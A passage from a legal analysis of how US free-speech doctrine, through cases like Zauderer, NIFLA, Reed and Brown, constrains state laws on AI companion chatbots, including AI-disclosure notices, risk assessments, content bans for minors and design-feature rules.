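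Fraser and colleagues want governments to go further and impose an open-ended duty of care on companion operators, because lists of specific risks miss the power a company gains over someone attached to its product. The First Amendment doesn't apply in Australia, whose online safety code they compare with the laws of New York and California. An American legislature could reduce the First Amendment risk by enforcing such a duty through orders to change the product and fining only companies that disobey.

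### Notices and compelled speech

Governments usually can't force people to say things, but they have more freedom to make businesses disclose facts about a product. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), some lawyers' ads said that clients paid no fee unless they won. The Supreme Court let Ohio require such ads to mention that clients who lost might still owe litigation costs. Under that ruling, a state may require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome.

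The statement "You are talking to an AI" fits that test well. *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988) also supports requiring it. The Court struck down a rule that made professional fundraisers tell donors how much of the money they had raised in the past had reached charity, but it said a state could require them to disclose that they were professionals. An AI phone agent that has to introduce itself as AI is in much the same position.

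Other notices are more open to legal challenge. California's reminder also tells minors to take a break, which is advice an operator may disagree with. A warning that companions cause dependence would be contested too. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked Texas from making pornography sites warn visitors that the material might be addictive, but allowed the state to require age checks.

Operators can also object to the size and frequency of notices. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court rejected a California notice for pregnancy centres that could have required a centre to surround a two-word billboard message with a 29-word government statement. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, a federal judge in 2024 blocked most of a California law on AI-made election material, partly because the label had to be as large as the largest text in a video and could fill the screen. The judge later struck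 down the law. Colorado's draft similarly requires a permanent notice in type at least as large as any other on the interface. A state could answer that a line of text above a chat window leaves plenty of room for the conversation, though this is less clear on a screen as small as a watch's.

Written risk assessments may face the same objection. In 2024 the federal appeals court for the western states held that California probably couldn't make online companies report on the risk that children would see harmful material, because the reports required companies to give opinions about speech. California's Adam's Law also requires risk assessments. The state will want to present these as reports on how a product works, like a toymaker's tests for small parts.

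### Bans on what a chatbot may say

Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to a law that applies to speech because of its subject or message, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015). The state must then prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually loses.

New York's S 9051, which would forbid AI companions to give minors personal opinions or flattery, restricts speech based on its content. An operator would rely heavily on *Brown*, in which the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The Court found that the state's psychological studies showed at most a correlation with small effects and did not prove that the games made children aggressive. The evidence on warm chatbots has the same weakness, because the link Kim and colleagues found with anxiety is also only a correlation.

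States have two good replies to free speech challenges. First, they are regulating a product's design and a commercial relationship with a child, which is roughly the approach that let *Garcia* proceed. Second, the law has long punished deception in trade. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court held that a lie doesn't lose protection merely because it is false, but it left governments free to punish fraud. A ban on AI claiming to be human is therefore easier to defend if it covers paying customers rather than every conversation. Concern about free speech may help explain why SB 1001 covers only sales and votes.

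The GUARD Act would ban minors from AI companions altogether, which would also block speech they have a right to, such as a detective story they write with a companion. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornography sites check visitors' ages, but children have no right to that material. Defending the GUARD Act's ban would require evidence that narrower protections don't work.

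The two lines of cases place conflicting demands on drafters. A legislature that lists forbidden sentences to answer a vagueness objection makes it clearer that the law regulates content. Rules about features other than messages avoid much of this conflict. In 2025 the same western appeals court let California, for the time being, restrict personalised social media feeds for minors, but blocked a provision on displaying the number of "likes" because it singled out particular content. Under that approach, a rule that turns off a chatbot's memory by default or forbids rewards at unpredictable intervals has a better chance of surviving a court challenge than a list of things the chatbot may not say to a child.
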